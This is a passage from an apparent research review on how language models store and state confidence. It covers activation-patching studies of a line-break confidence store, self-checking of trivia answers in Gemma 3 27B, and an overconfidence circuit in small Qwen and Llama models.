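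| Swapping | Inserted activations from a question with much higher or lower confidence | Moved towards the other question's level |
| Blocking | Stopped the position that produces the rating from reading the line break | About 21% of ratings changed, against 10% in a control test |

The swap is the most informative intervention because it changed only the stored activations, not the question or answer. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had a smaller effect, and the same interventions on the next token had almost no effect. The effects also appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the position that produces the rating, which is consistent with information moving from the line break to that position.

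In another test, the researchers blocked that final position's direct access to the question and answer. This changed only about 10% of ratings, the same as in the control test, so the model was not assessing the answer from scratch when it received the request. The model was also not just reporting how probable the words of its answer had been, because measures of those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

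Kumaran and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main route to stated confidence but perhaps not the only one. Blocking the line break left most ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, blocking it had no more effect than the control, possibly because the information had already spread to the many tokens in between.

### How a stored assessment could blunt a critique

An objection comes after the answer, so it can't change the assessment the model has already stored at the line break. If asked for its confidence again, the model could retrieve that assessment and give the same figure, however good the objection is. The stored assessment would anchor the new rating even if the model had never stated a number, and hiding an earlier rating would not remove the assessment while the answer remained in the conversation.

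This would also help explain why considering alternatives during reasoning works better than critiquing the answer afterwards. A reasoning model considers the alternatives before it writes its final answer, so the stored assessment can reflect them. But storage can't fully explain how models respond to objections, since complaints from users and advice from other models often change stated confidence a great deal.

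Nobody appears to have tested this step directly. The closest experiment is in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then received each answer again, labelled it correct or incorrect, and gave a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

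The model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It missed most of its mistakes, but its rejections were very informative because it rejected wrong answers at 16 times the rate of right ones. Confidence should therefore fall from about 76% to 16% after a rejection and rise to 82% after an acceptance.

The model's activations at the line break, before the instruction to check, already predicted its verdict almost perfectly (AUROC 0.986). Among wrong answers alone, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the analysis. Scrambling the answer almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors, and restoring the activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. The check seems to draw on the same stored assessment as the confidence rating, so a self-critique may often repeat a judgement that the first rating already reflects.

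The overlap is incomplete. Among wrong answers, the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of its words had an AUROC of only 0.715. The model therefore had information about its errors that its first rating didn't reflect, and a check could improve calibration by drawing on it. The researchers asked for confidence only before the check, so they couldn't tell whether a second rating would have used this information. They also asked for a yes-or-no verdict without reasons. A direct test would put a sound objection, an unsound one or none between the answer and the request for confidence, and then block the model from reading either the objection or the line break.

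Detecting an error was also easier than correcting one. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, and stated confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed. The stored activations predicted this only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.614).

### A circuit that inflates confidence

If a model inflates its confidence in whatever answer it has given, an objection has to overcome that added confidence as well. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that cause this inflation in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and measured how much the model's tendency to give high rather than low ratings changed.

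They concentrated on cases in which a model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one, and traced which connections between the model's components accounted for the difference. In each model, 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the preference for high ratings. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones mattered on different sets of questions.

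The researchers then subtracted a fixed pattern from the activations of the ten most important components while the model rated its confidence. On one set of questions, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.063 in Llama. Gains were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the best reductions were about 33% and 57%.

This result is good evidence that the components contribute to overconfidence, but the intervention is closer to statistical recalibration than to a critique, because it subtracts the same pattern for every answer. Stronger intervention could also make the ratings less informative. Replacing the components' activations with an average lowered Llama's ECE to 0.018, but its Brier score was 0.161, compared with 0.146 after the milder change. Because the answers were the same in both cases, the worse Brier score despite better calibration means that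 the confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers less well.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the model having given an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as an assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The two accounts are compatible if a model combines an informative assessment with a general tendency towards high confidence. Zhao and colleagues also chose cases in which the model had misjudged its answer, where one would expect an informative assessment to matter least. They did not test whether an objection weakens the circuit.

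These internal studies cover only five open-weight models, none larger than 27 billion parameters, and mostly test short answers given without written reasoning. One result that matters for critiques comes from Magistral Small, the only reasoning model among them. Unlike in the other models, replacing its activations at the line break with an average did not disrupt its confidence rating, apparently because it had also stored confidence information throughout its reasoning.
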